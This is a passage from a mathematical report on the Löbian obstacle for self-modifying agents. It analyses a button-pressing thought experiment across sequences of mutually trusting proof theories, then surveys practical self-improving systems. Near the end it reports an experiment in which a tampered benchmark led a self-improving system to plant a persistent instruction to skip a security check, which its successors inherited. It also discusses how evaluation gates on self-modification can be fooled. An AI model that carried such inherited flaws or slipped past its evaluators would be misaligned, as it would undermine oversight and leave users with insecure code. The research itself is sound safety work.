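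A contradiction would need a finite proof, which can use only finitely many of these refutations. Any finite set of them leaves open the possibility that some later agent presses. With a single theory, the agents reached a contradiction by proving G(t+1) for all t at once, so one proof covered every agent. The corresponding general statement here is "for every n, T<sub>n</sub> trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>". T<sub>0</sub> may be able to prove each instance of this statement without being able to prove the general statement.

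In fact, if the theories are consistent, PA must not be able to prove it. Suppose PA did prove the following.

1. For every n, T<sub>n</sub> extends PA and trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>.

It could then continue:

2. For every n, □<sub>n</sub>G(n+1). These are the six lines above, for all n together.
3. For every n, agent n waits. This is the agents' rule.
4. Not G(1).

T<sub>0</sub> contains PA, so it would prove "not G(1)" as well as G(1). Every later theory would contradict itself in the same way.

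Logicians knew a stronger form of this long before 2013, in which each theory only has to prove that the next one is consistent. Even so, there is no sequence of consistent theories extending PA that a program can list and for which PA proves that every theory meets this requirement. Łełyk and Walsh attribute the result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who were answering a question from Haim Gaifman.

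The most obvious definition of a sequence has this problem. Let each T<sub>n</sub> be PA plus the axioms of trust in T<sub>n+1</sub>, for every n. PA can then prove from the definition that each theory trusts the next, so the theories are all inconsistent. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) gives a different proof, due to Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein. Sawin showed that all sequences satisfying the definition are equivalent, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to a later one and no theory comes last. One such sequence consists entirely of theories that prove every sentence, since trusting a T<sub>n+1</sub> that proves every sentence makes T<sub>n</sub> do so too. Unlike the equation for G, the definition has only one solution up to equivalence, so every T<sub>n</sub> must be inconsistent.

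### A consistent sequence

To get a consistent sequence, the designers must make each theory trust the next without letting PA prove that this goes on forever. Visser studied such sequences in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), 25 years before the button argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff arrived at one again in work announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

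The trick is an escape clause that never takes effect. Define T<sub>n</sub> as follows:

- If no number from 0 to n codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, T<sub>n</sub> is PA plus the axioms of trust in T<sub>n+1</sub>.
- Otherwise, T<sub>n</sub> is just PA.

A program can list these theories because checking the numbers up to n is a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the search never finds a contradiction and every theory trusts the next. But PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it can't prove the general statement that caused the trouble.

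We still need to show that the theories are consistent. Łełyk and Walsh prove this for a version of Visser's sequence, and Fallenstein gives nearly the same proof for a related sequence. The first half of the proof takes place inside ZFC.

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction.
2. Then T<sub>n</sub> is PA, which ZFC proves sound.
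3. T<sub>n−1</sub> is PA plus trust in T<sub>n</sub>. Since T<sub>n</sub> is sound, these axioms are true, so T<sub>n−1</sub> is sound.
4. The same step takes us to T<sub>n−2</sub>, T<sub>n−3</sub> and, after n steps in all, T<sub>0</sub>. So T<sub>0</sub> is sound and therefore consistent.

ZFC thus proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T<sub>0</sub> is consistent". Turned round, this is "if T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

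The second half is argued outside ZFC. If T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent, some finite proof would show this, and ZFC could check it. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> is too. The consistency of the later theories follows one at a time. T<sub>0</sub> trusts T<sub>1</sub>, so it proves that T<sub>1</sub> is consistent. If T<sub>1</sub> were inconsistent, T<sub>0</sub> could also prove that by calculation, and would contradict itself.

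It's a slightly dizzying argument, because it establishes the consistency of T<sub>0</sub> by way of a supposition that is almost certainly false.

### What the theories prove about the button

We know from the button that T<sub>0</sub> proves something false, and this construction lets us say more exactly what. PA plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent" proves that the escape clause never takes effect, so it proves that every theory trusts the next, and by the four lines above it proves "not G(1)". T<sub>0</sub> contains PA and proves G(1), so it proves that ZFC is inconsistent, as does every other theory in the sequence.

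According to T<sub>0</sub>, therefore, a contradiction in ZFC turns up at some step n. From then on, every agent uses plain PA. If PA is consistent, these agents can't prove that their successors will press the button, so they press it. T<sub>0</sub> proves that PA is consistent, because it trusts T<sub>1</sub>, which contains PA. So according to T<sub>0</sub>, agent n presses and all the earlier agents were right to wait.

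The agents in the previous section that waited for a program to find a contradiction in PA made a similar mistake. In a model of T<sub>0</sub>, the contradiction in ZFC appears only at an infinitely large step.

Visser says that hierarchies of this kind "rest on presumption" because in T<sub>0</sub> we claim to know that T<sub>1</sub> is reliable, in T<sub>1</sub> we claim to know that T<sub>2</sub> is, and so on without end. He calls the theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and gives this as his reason for studying them. The more familiar hierarchies are built upward from a theory such as PA. One adds the statement that the theory is sound, then the statement that the resulting theory is sound, and so on, so each new axiom depends on theories one has already accepted.

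*On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) surveys a pattern in the theories that mathematicians ordinarily use, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory. When logicians order these theories by consistency strength, every descending sequence ends after finitely many steps. All known exceptions are artificial theories built using self-reference or similar tricks. Nobody has proved that the pattern must hold, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of a "natural" theory. If it does hold, agents that use only natural theories and always trust their successors' theories will eventually run out of theories.

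### Objections to the theorem and to the sequence

In the forum post by Fallenstein that MIRI designated for discussion of its 2013 notes, one commenter objected that the proof in Yudkowsky's note assumed, without saying so, that a formula of arithmetic can define the sequence of theories. There are more such sequences than there are formulas, so most of them can't be defined this way.

Fallenstein agreed that the assumption was missing. The button proof needs it to state G(1), which is about all the later agents together. Each of those agents uses a different theory, so writing G(1) down requires a single formula that defines what T<sub>n</sub> proves for every n.

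As the commenter also said, the assumption has to hold for any sequence of theories that an AI would use. Suppose agent 0 writes agent 1's proof checker, agent 1 writes agent 2's, and so on. If the agents are all deterministic programs in an environment that a computer could simulate, then a program can list their theories by running the agents one after another.

*Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a result without this gap for richer theories, which can express statements about sets of numbers as well as about numbers. Such a theory is called Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-sound if all its theorems of the form "for every set X of numbers", followed by an arithmetical statement about X, are true. Among theories that extend a fairly modest base theory, there is no endless sequence in which each proves the next Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-sound. This includes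 sequences that cannot be defined, because a sequence of theories can be coded as a set of numbers, and the theories can prove statements about that set without a formula that describes it.

The commenter also objected that one can always collapse a computable sequence of theories into a single theory, so there was never any hope that such a sequence would be useful. Fallenstein replied that the collapsed theory is just T<sub>0</sub>. If T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ, then T<sub>n</sub> can verify this, and because it trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>, it also proves φ. Repeating this step shows that T<sub>0</sub> proves everything that any of the theories proves.

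An agent that uses T<sub>1</sub> therefore gives up some deductive power compared with one that uses T<sub>0</sub>. The existence of a stronger theory isn't a good reason to reject T<sub>1</sub>, though. T<sub>0</sub> is itself weaker than T<sub>0</sub> plus the statement that T<sub>0</sub> is consistent, and the same reasoning would rule out every sound theory, including PA. In Fallenstein's view, it is enough that an agent using T<sub>0</sub> can build a successor that uses T<sub>1</sub> and can't build one that uses T<sub>0</sub>.

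This seems right as a reply to the collapse objection. But it doesn't make an unsound sequence safe to use, and Fallenstein said that one wouldn't literally want to use unsound theories. Fallenstein's note from the same workshop describes a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent.

### How much trust the argument needs

Every theory in the sequence is unsound if each one fully trusts the next, but not if each one trusts only that the next is consistent. The button argument helps locate the boundary between these two levels of trust, because it requires trust only for the sentences G(2), G(3) and so on.

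As with a single theory, P(t) is Π1 and G(t) is Σ2. A theory is Σ2-sound if all its Σ2 theorems are true. Line 3 requires only that T<sub>t</sub> prove that T<sub>t+1</sub> is Σ2-sound. The false statement that T<sub>t</sub> proves, G(t+1), is also Σ2.

The six lines prove a sharper theorem. If a program lists a sequence of theories that extend PA, and each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound, then none of them is Σ2-sound.

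Pakhomov and Walsh proved this in a slightly more general form, for theories that extend elementary arithmetic (EA), which is much weaker than PA. They require the theories to be Π3-sound, which is equivalent to being Σ2-sound. Their proof doesn't involve agents. It starts by supposing that there is a sequence of the forbidden kind in which T<sub>0</sub> is Σ2-sound.

1. Drop T<sub>0</sub> from the front. In the sequence that is left, each theory still proves the next one Σ2-sound. This fact has the form "for every n, there is a proof", so it is Π2, a form that starts with "for all" followed by "there is".
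2. A Σ2-sound theory is consistent with every true Π2 statement, since otherwise it would prove that statement's negation, a false Σ2 statement. So T<sub>0</sub> is consistent with the fact in step 1.
3. T<sub>0</sub> also proves that T<sub>1</sub>, the first theory of the shortened sequence, is Σ2-sound.
4. So T<sub>0</sub> is consistent with the statement that a sequence of the forbidden kind exists.

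EA can carry out this argument, so EA plus "a sequence of the forbidden kind exists" proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

Both proofs work by moving one step along the line and finding the same situation there. The button version doesn't use Gödel's second theorem, because the agents' rule already contains the necessary self-reference.

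For Σ1 statements the answer is different. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a sequence of Σ1-sound theories, listed by a program, in which each proves the next one Σ1-sound. Their construction also uses a countdown from an event that never happens. It involves IΣ2, a part of PA that allows induction only for Σ2 statements. The theory T<sub>n</sub> is EA plus one extra axiom, which says roughly this:

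- some number *p* codes an IΣ2 proof of a false Σ1 statement; and
- if we start from EA and add trust for Σ1 statements *p* − *n* times over, the resulting theory is still Σ1-sound.

This axiom is false, because IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 statements. But adding it to EA doesn't lead to any false Σ1 theorems, by a version of Gödel's second theorem for a stronger kind of provability. Similarly, one level down, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is still consistent.

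The case n = 7 shows why T<sub>n</sub> trusts T<sub>n+1</sub>. EA can prove that none of the numbers from 0 to 7 codes an IΣ2 proof of a false Σ1 statement. So T<sub>7</sub> proves that *p* is greater than 7, which leaves at least one round of trust. T<sub>7</sub> uses that round to prove that T<sub>8</sub>, which has one round fewer, is Σ1-sound. The number *p* has to be larger than every ordinary number, so the agents never reach the end of the countdown.

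The table sums up the position for sequences that a program can list.

| Each theory proves that the next is | Can the theories themselves have this property? |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes, and they can even be sound |
| Σ1-sound | Yes |
| Σ2-sound | No |
| Sound for all arithmetical statements | No, although they can be consistent |

### Agents with limited searches

The Σ1 case matters for real programs, which have to limit their searches. Suppose agent t presses unless it finds a proof of G(t+1) in T<sub>t</sub> of at most *k*(t) symbols. The limit might be 1,000 + t<sup>2</sup>, 2<sup>t</sup>, or any other rule for which the theories can prove that each agent's search ends.

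With such a limit, G(t) is a Σ1 statement. The agents can use a sequence of Σ1-sound theories in which each theory proves the next one Σ1-sound. That is enough trust for line 3 of the derivation, so each T<sub>t</sub> proves G(t+1) as before. But T<sub>t</sub> is now Σ1-sound, so G(t+1) is true, which means some later agent presses the button.

That agent presses because the proof it is searching for exists but is too long for it to find. If every agent found its proof, nobody would press and G(1) would be false, which Σ1-soundness rules out. The same reasoning applies from any later starting point, so infinitely many agents must fail to find their proofs. The agents that find a proof and wait are right to do so, since a later agent will press.

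The argument works for any limit of the kind described, so even a very generous one would not let every agent succeed. To prove G(t+1), agent t needs a proof that T<sub>t+1</sub> is Σ1-sound, plus a few lines whose length grows only with the number of digits in t. Those lines soon fit easily under a limit such as 2<sup>t</sup>, so the soundness proofs must exceed the limit again and again, however fast it rises.

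In Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence, the length may come from T<sub>t</sub> having to prove that no number up to t codes an IΣ2 proof of a false Σ1 statement. The direct way is to take every Σ1 statement with an IΣ2 proof coded by a number up to t, and find a number that makes the statement true. The smallest such number can be astronomically large even when the IΣ2 proof is short.

Removing the search limit altogether doesn't help the agents that try to wait. Without a limit, a program searches until it finds a proof that somebody will press. It can't press the button itself, because it would do so only after a failed search, and its search never fails in finite time. PA proves this from the program's code, so a consistent theory that contains PA doesn't prove that anybody will press, and the program searches forever without pressing.

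Visser's sequence, by contrast, fails even with limited searches. Each theory's trust in the next is an axiom, so the proof of G(t+1) takes only a few lines. Every agent finds its proof if the search limit starts high enough and rises slowly to leave room for the digits of t. No agent then presses the button, so G(1) is a false Σ1 theorem of T<sub>0</sub>. This agrees with Łełyk and Walsh, who note that Visser's theories are not Σ1-sound.

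A sequence of Σ1-sound theories thus gets the button pressed, but Σ1-soundness alone doesn't guarantee a press by any particular date. The first agent whose proof doesn't fit will press, and this might be agent 3 or an agent too far in the future to matter.

### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked Pakhomov and Walsh's question for sequences that are harder to compute. A program could still list the axioms of each theory, but no program could compute which theory comes nth. One might instead find the nth theory using an oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given program ever stops.

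In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. The description makes no difference if a program can list the sequence, because each theory can then calculate the next one. If no program can list it, T<sub>n</sub> may prove that the next theory is Σ2-sound under one description but not under another.

They compare two kinds of description. A formula can pick out the axioms of each theory directly, by expressing "x is an axiom of T<sub>n</sub>", or it can pick out a program that lists them, by expressing "program number x lists the axioms of T<sub>n</sub>". The results below are for Σ2-sound theories that extend PA, where each theory proves that the next one, as the formula describes it, is Σ2-sound.

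| What the formula picks out | No such sequence if the formula is | A sequence exists with a formula that is |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms of T<sub>n</sub> | Σ1 | Π1 |
| A program that lists the axioms | Σ2 | Π2 |

The same pattern continues for trust in more complicated statements. For Σ3-sound theories, for example, every entry in the table goes up by one.

A sequence of programs computable with a halting oracle has a Σ2 description, so the table rules it out as long as each theory proves that the formula picks out some program for the next step. This condition also lets Łełyk and Walsh rule out a looser arrangement, in which T<sub>n</sub> proves that a particular program, say number 4,127, lists a Σ2-sound theory but need not prove that this program comes next. An oracle one level stronger, which answers the halting problem for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, is enough to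 compute a sequence of the Π2 kind.

Their constructions adapt Visser's escape clause, which would take effect if a contradiction were found in set theory. Here, T<sub>n</sub> trusts the next theory unless some number up to n codes a proof, in a certain strong theory, of a false Σ2 statement. The strong theory proves no false Σ2 statements, so this clause never takes effect either. But no program can check in general whether a Σ2 statement is false, which is why no program can list the sequence.

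The button example shows why the earlier argument doesn't apply when the axioms have a Π1 description. The statement that T<sub>t</sub> proves G(t+1) is now Σ2, because it means that there is a proof and that everything the proof uses as an axiom passes a Π1 test. P(t) is the statement that no such proof exists, so it is Π2, and G(t) becomes Σ3. Agents whose theories let them trust their successors only about Σ2 statements can't carry out line 3, so they have no general argument for waiting.

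However, an agent couldn't use such a sequence, because each agent in it would have to give its successor a theory that no program could select.

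## Weaker forms of trust under which the button is pressed

The agent waits because its theory lets it trust later agents on the statement that somebody will press the button. If designers weaken that trust, the agent presses the button, but it can no longer justify some other actions, including harmless changes to its own code.

### No trust

An agent that uses ZFC without trust axioms can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses the button at once by default. This is why Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle ZFC's solution to the paradox.

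Without such proofs, the agent also rejects changes that nobody would object to. Suppose engineers offer it a better suggester and leave its checker and fallback unchanged. The change looks safe because a bad suggestion still can't get past the checker, which is the reason the designers approved the original agent. The agent can't reproduce their argument, so it turns down the better suggester.

The obstacle leads the agent to press the button only because pressing is the default. If the designers make waiting the default instead, the suggester can still easily prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, since no outcome is worth more than 1. If it offers that proof, the agent presses. But if it returns an error, the agent waits, and a deterministic suggester will return the same error at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Waiting corresponds to "do nothing", the fallback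 that Fallenstein and Soares suggest for a powerful AI because it is unlikely to destroy the world.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a default of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as an agent with a suggester and a checker. Its fallback is to become another such agent, with the same kind of fallback, and so on. Like the ZFC agent, it can't trust a successor that uses the same theory. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

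The button shows how much the default matters. In the following version, worked out here, each machine carries on unless T proves that pressing now is strictly better, and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing now is strictly better exactly when no later machine presses, so

P(t) holds exactly when □(not G(t+1)).

T proves each of these lines:

1. If T is inconsistent, every machine presses, because T proves everything.
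2. (not G(t+1)) → Con. This is line 1 turned round.
3. □(not G(t+1)) → □Con. Necessitation and distribution.
4. □Con → □(0 = 1). Gödel's second theorem.
5. P(t) → □(0 = 1). The machines' rule, with lines 3 and 4.

If T is consistent, no Gödel machine ever presses the button, because each one would need a proof in T that the later ones won't press. The later ones never press, but T can't prove this. Neither the ZFC agent nor the Gödel machine trusts its successors, but the Löbian obstacle makes the ZFC agent press and keeps the Gödel machine from pressing.

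Two small changes can get the machine to press. If there is a penalty for delay, T can prove that pressing is strictly better than waiting, and the machine presses immediately. If the machine instead accepts any action at least as good as carrying on, it may press, provided its suggester proposes pressing.

### A finite stack of theories

The simplest way to give each successor a weaker theory is a finite stack. Let S<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, and let each S<sub>n+1</sub> be S<sub>n</sub> plus the axioms of trust in S<sub>n</sub>. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. (This is an infinite number so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC, and set theorists often assume that there is one.)

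Agent 0 uses the theory S<sub>7</sub>, agent 1 uses S<sub>6</sub>, and so on down to agent 7, which uses ZFC. ZFC is the lowest theory in the stack, so all later agents use it too. Each agent waits exactly when its theory proves that a later agent will press the button.

| Agent | Theory | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | S<sub>0</sub> (ZFC) | G(8) is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, which ZFC can't prove | Presses |
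| 6 | S<sub>1</sub> | S<sub>1</sub> trusts ZFC, so it proves ZFC consistent and therefore proves P(7) | Waits |
| 0 to 5 | S<sub>7</sub> to S<sub>2</sub> | These theories contain S<sub>1</sub>, so they also prove P(7) | Wait |

Seven agents wait and the eighth presses. All seven were right to wait, because agent 7 does press.

For this task, S<sub>1</sub> would have been enough for agent 0. The extra layers matter when a successor makes choices that its parent can't work out in advance, because the parent then has to trust the successor's proofs, and the successor has to trust its own successor's proofs.

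The height of the stack limits how many steps the agents can take, because each step uses up a layer, even if the agent leaves its code unchanged. At one decision per second, seven layers last seven seconds, and a year takes about 31.5 million layers. A program can easily list the axioms of S<sub>31,500,000</sub>, but the agent at the bottom of that stack still can't approve any successor that uses ZFC. The designers can avoid fixing the height in advance by combining the axioms of all the S<sub>n</sub> into one theory and having the first agent trust that theory. Its successor can then pick any n, but after that only n layers remain. Fallenstein and Soares call the finite stack not particularly satisfactory, but hope that it points towards something better.

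### Trust in Π1 statements

An endless line is possible if each agent trusts the next only about Π1 statements, the ones of the form "for all n". Fallenstein's 2013 note, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano, gives a sequence of sound theories for this purpose. Let ψ(n) say that n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction. Then T<sub>n</sub> is PA plus one axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>).

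To see why each theory proves the next one consistent, take n = 7. PA proves by calculation that 7 doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. So T<sub>7</sub> proves ψ(7) and, with its axiom, derives Con(T<sub>8</sub>). If ZFC is consistent, this works for every n.

The consistency proof for Visser's sequence works here too, with almost no change. Unlike Visser's theories, these are also sound, because T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, which makes the only axiom that T<sub>n</sub> adds to PA true.

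T<sub>n</sub> can prove that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent and that a consistent theory containing PA has no false Π1 theorems, so it can prove that every Π1 theorem of T<sub>n+1</sub> is true. This is enough for a goal such as "never destroy the world". The successor takes an action *b* only if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves "if I take *b*, the world is never destroyed". If a program can check whether the successor takes *b*, that sentence is Π1, so the parent can conclude that it is true. Every agent in an infinite sequence can approve its successor in this way.

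"Somebody eventually presses" is not Π1, so these agents cannot use the trust step in the button argument. Somebody must press, because otherwise every T<sub>t</sub> would have proved the false statement G(t+1), which is impossible for sound theories. This doesn't establish when, but the following argument, worked out for this report, shows that agent 0 presses at once. Let U be PA plus "ZFC is consistent". U proves the extra axiom of every T<sub>t</sub>, so it proves everything that T<sub>t</sub> does.

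1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent but PA is consistent. Then infinitely many numbers s code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and for each of them T<sub>s</sub> is plain PA. If PA were inconsistent, all the agents would wait, so G(s+1) implies that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove G(s+1), and agent s presses. PA can carry out this whole argument.
2. Now reason in U, and suppose that U is inconsistent. Then PA proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and so does T<sub>t</sub>. T<sub>t</sub> also proves that PA is consistent, so by line 1 it proves G(t+1), and agent t waits. This holds for every t, so nobody presses.
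3. Line 2 turned round is a theorem of U: if any agent presses, U is consistent.
4. If T<sub>t</sub> proved G(t+1), U would prove it too, and by line 3 U would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U would then be inconsistent.

U is consistent if ZFC is, so no T<sub>t</sub> proves G(t+1), and any agent in the line would press if its turn came.

These agents can no longer leave an open-ended task to a successor, but they can still leave one that has a deadline. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses by time 100. T<sub>100</sub> refutes the claim that a later agent will press in time, so agent 100 presses if and only if T<sub>100</sub> is consistent. T<sub>99</sub> proves that T<sub>100</sub> is consistent, so agent 99 waits. All the earlier agents wait too, because their theories prove everything that T<sub>99</sub> proves. Agent 100 then presses. If all the agents used PA instead,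 agent 0 would press immediately, because PA can't prove that the last agent will press.

Each theory in the line is weaker than the one before, since T<sub>n</sub> proves Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>) and T<sub>n+1</sub> doesn't. One standard measure of a theory's strength is its proof-theoretic ordinal, a possibly infinite number that reflects how much induction the theory can justify. But ordinals can't decrease forever, so, as Fallenstein points out, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

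### The forerunner, and a limit on PA

Logicians had already shown that such a sequence exists. The limit on PA from the previous section is one half of a theorem that Łełyk and Walsh credit to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. The other half is that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories extending PA, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.

Fallenstein mentions that a Löbian argument gives the limit on PA for the 2013 sequence. One such argument starts by assuming that PA proves that every T<sub>n</sub> extends PA and proves Con(T<sub>n+1</sub>). Let φ be the sentence "every T<sub>n</sub> is inconsistent", and reason in PA.

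1. Suppose □<sub>PA</sub>φ. Every T<sub>n</sub> contains PA, so every T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is inconsistent.
2. Every T<sub>n</sub> also proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent. So every T<sub>n</sub> is inconsistent, which is φ.
3. So □<sub>PA</sub>φ → φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. T<sub>0</sub> then proves both that T<sub>1</sub> is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so T<sub>0</sub> contradicts itself.

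The 2013 sequence avoids this in the same way as Visser's, because PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n but can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n. An agent has to justify only its own successor, so it doesn't need the general statement.

### Discounted goals as Π1 statements

Trust in Π1 statements covers more goals than it first appears to. Suppose an agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at each time step, and the discount factors γ<sub>t</sub> have a finite sum. Fallenstein and Soares then ask the suggester to prove that its action *a* has at least as large a discounted total as the default:

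Σ γ<sub>t</sub> · EU(*o*, *a*, t) ≥ Σ γ<sub>t</sub> · EU(*o*, default, t).

Here EU(*o*, *a*, t) is the expected utility at the t-th future step, and both sums run over all t. This is formula (9) of their paper. It compares two infinite sums, which no program can add up term by term. Their formula (10) replaces it with endlessly many finite comparisons. For all numbers m and n:

Σ<sub>t≤m</sub> γ<sub>t</sub> · EU(*o*, *a*, t) + Σ<sub>t>m</sub> γ<sub>t</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>t≤n</sub> γ<sub>t</sub> · EU(*o*, default, t).

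The left side is an optimistic estimate of *a*, which counts what *a* earns up to step m and assumes the maximum, 1, at every later step. The right side is a pessimistic estimate of the default, which counts what the default earns up to step n and nothing afterwards. If (9) is true, the optimistic estimate is never below the pessimistic one. If (9) is false, *a* is worse than the default by some fixed margin, and for large enough m and n the estimates are so close to the true totals that the optimistic one falls below the pessimistic one. So the formulas are equivalent.

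If the utilities, the factors and the sum of all the factors are fractions that a program can compute, a program can check (10) for any given m and n, so (10) is a Π1 statement. The program computes the sum of the factors after step m by subtracting the earlier factors from the total.

In the button problem, suppose the discount factor at step t is 0.9<sup>t</sup>, and the agents receive 1 at the step when somebody presses and 0 at every other step. Pressing now is worth 1. If nobody ever presses, the optimistic estimate of waiting is the sum of the factors after step m, which is 10 × 0.9<sup>m+1</sup>. This sum falls from 1.09 at m = 20 to 0.98 at m = 21. A program can therefore find a counterexample to the claim that endless waiting is as good as pressing now, so no consistent theory that contains PA proves that claim. Without discounting, no calculation up to a fixed step can rule out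 a later press.

This also helps an agent that should wait. In the earlier example of the better tool, waiting was worth 0.72, against 0.5 for acting now, but only if the successor would act, and the agent had no way to trust it. Now suppose the successor makes the attempt by default. It departs from that default only with a proof of (9) in T<sub>n+1</sub>, and T<sub>n</sub> trusts such proofs. The agent can then conclude that waiting is worth at least 0.72, so it waits for the tool. Fallenstein and Soares report that a general result of this kind holds, but omit the details for lack of space. However, these agents can't work for a goal whose value lies mostly in an unbounded future.

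### Changing the time, the licence or the logic

Another idea is to let a proof found at time t support only a statement about time t+1, since parent and successor act at different times. This fails as a general rule, because the agent can prove "there is a time t with t = 0" and would then infer "there is a time t with t+1 = 0", which is false of the natural numbers.

Limiting the rule to the goal avoids that contradiction but doesn't get the button pressed. If the goal is "at some time the button is pressed, having been unpressed just before", the parent reasons that its successor will either press or have a proof of the goal. In the second case, the shifted rule implies that the goal holds one step later. But a press one step later is still a press at some time, so the goal holds and the parent waits. Parametric polymorphism, a more careful construction, also uses the difference in time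 steps but only partly solves the problem.

Weaver weakens what a machine must prove before it acts. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write △φ for "φ is assertible". In Weaver's system φ implies △φ, but △φ does not in general imply φ. The system can prove that each of its own theorems is assertible, so it can infer △φ from □φ without becoming inconsistent through Löb's theorem. It is consistent if the arithmetic it starts from is sound. Weaver then adds a rule that △φ licenses any action that φ licenses. A machine that has proved only "A or □A" can now infer △A and act.

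Approving a successor is harder, because the parent has to vouch for everything the successor may do. One of Weaver's suggestions is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act. This works in the button case, where agent 0 presses because it knows that nobody else can. However, agent 0 can no longer delegate any actions.

Weaver's other suggestion allows endless delegation. Agent t needs a proof of the goal with κ<sub>t</sub> copies of △ in front, where κ<sub>t</sub> is always κ<sub>t+1</sub> + 1. Weaver doesn't apply this to the button. To do so, suppose agent t may wait if the system proves △<sup>κ<sub>t</sub></sup>G(t+1), and waits whenever it may.

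1. Agent t+1 presses, or the system proves △<sup>κ<sub>t+1</sub></sup>G(t+2).
2. If agent t+1 presses, G(t+1) holds, and it remains true with any number of △s in front.
3. Otherwise, what the system proves is assertible. This adds one △ and gives △<sup>κ<sub>t</sub></sup>G(t+2).
4. G(t+2) implies G(t+1), so △<sup>κ<sub>t</sub></sup>G(t+1) holds in both cases.

Every agent may wait, so nobody presses the button. The numbers κ<sub>0</sub>, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub> and so on go down by one forever, which ordinary numbers can't do. They behave like the infinitely large countdowns in the sequences of unsound theories. The system has to prove the false sentence G(1) only with κ<sub>0</sub> copies of △ in front of it, but the agents act on it all the same. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one.

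Another option is to weaken the logic so that the proof of Löb's theorem fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* does this by dropping the counterpart of inner necessitation, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Knowledge still implies truth, and beliefs still cannot contradict each other.

Removing inner necessitation doesn't help with the button, because the contradiction among the button agents never used it. The earlier argument about a single agent also works for knowledge. An agent that presses exactly when it doesn't know that it will press can prove that it presses. In these logics an agent knows every theorem, so it knows that it will press, and so by its rule it doesn't press. The logic can avoid this contradiction only if it can't express the agent's rule. If the agents act on belief instead of knowledge, the logic has no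 principle that a successor's beliefs are true. The agents then have no general argument for waiting, so they are in the same position as the ZFC agent.

### What recent work assumes in place of proof

Most systems that now modify themselves don't try to prove that a change is good. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical designs have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and outside benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of variants. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the machine evaluates these variants on benchmarks instead of requiring a proof that they are more useful.

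One of these designs, described in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), guarantees a limit on the total risk of error over all changes. It accepts a change only if fresh tests show an improvement. If the limit is 5 percent, the k-th test may have an error probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5 percent for the first test, about 0.8 percent for the second and about 0.0005 percent for the hundredth. The sum stays below 5 percent however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement does too. With a fixed risk of one in a thousand per rewrite, as in Yudkowsky's argument for proofs, the sum would grow without limit as rewrites accumulate.

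The guarantee assumes that the goal stays fixed and that no change can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of risk already spent. It covers only the score on the chosen test. If the test is whether the system presses the button within an hour, a version that waits scores 0 and a version that presses scores 1, so the tests will favour pressing. But a system gets no credit for work its successors will do after the test ends, even when leaving the work to them would be sensible.

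Tests can also pass a flaw on to successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with a self-improving system's benchmark. The system added a lasting instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The survey also warns that a change to the improvement process can invalidate earlier checks.

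No test that always finishes can correctly sort every program into good and bad. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call such a test a gate and count a program as good if it outputs 1. They then construct a program that runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The button agent's rule is similar, since a proof that somebody will press stops the agent from pressing. A gate that runs every candidate for a limited number of steps can be exactly right about the score within that limit. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true one.

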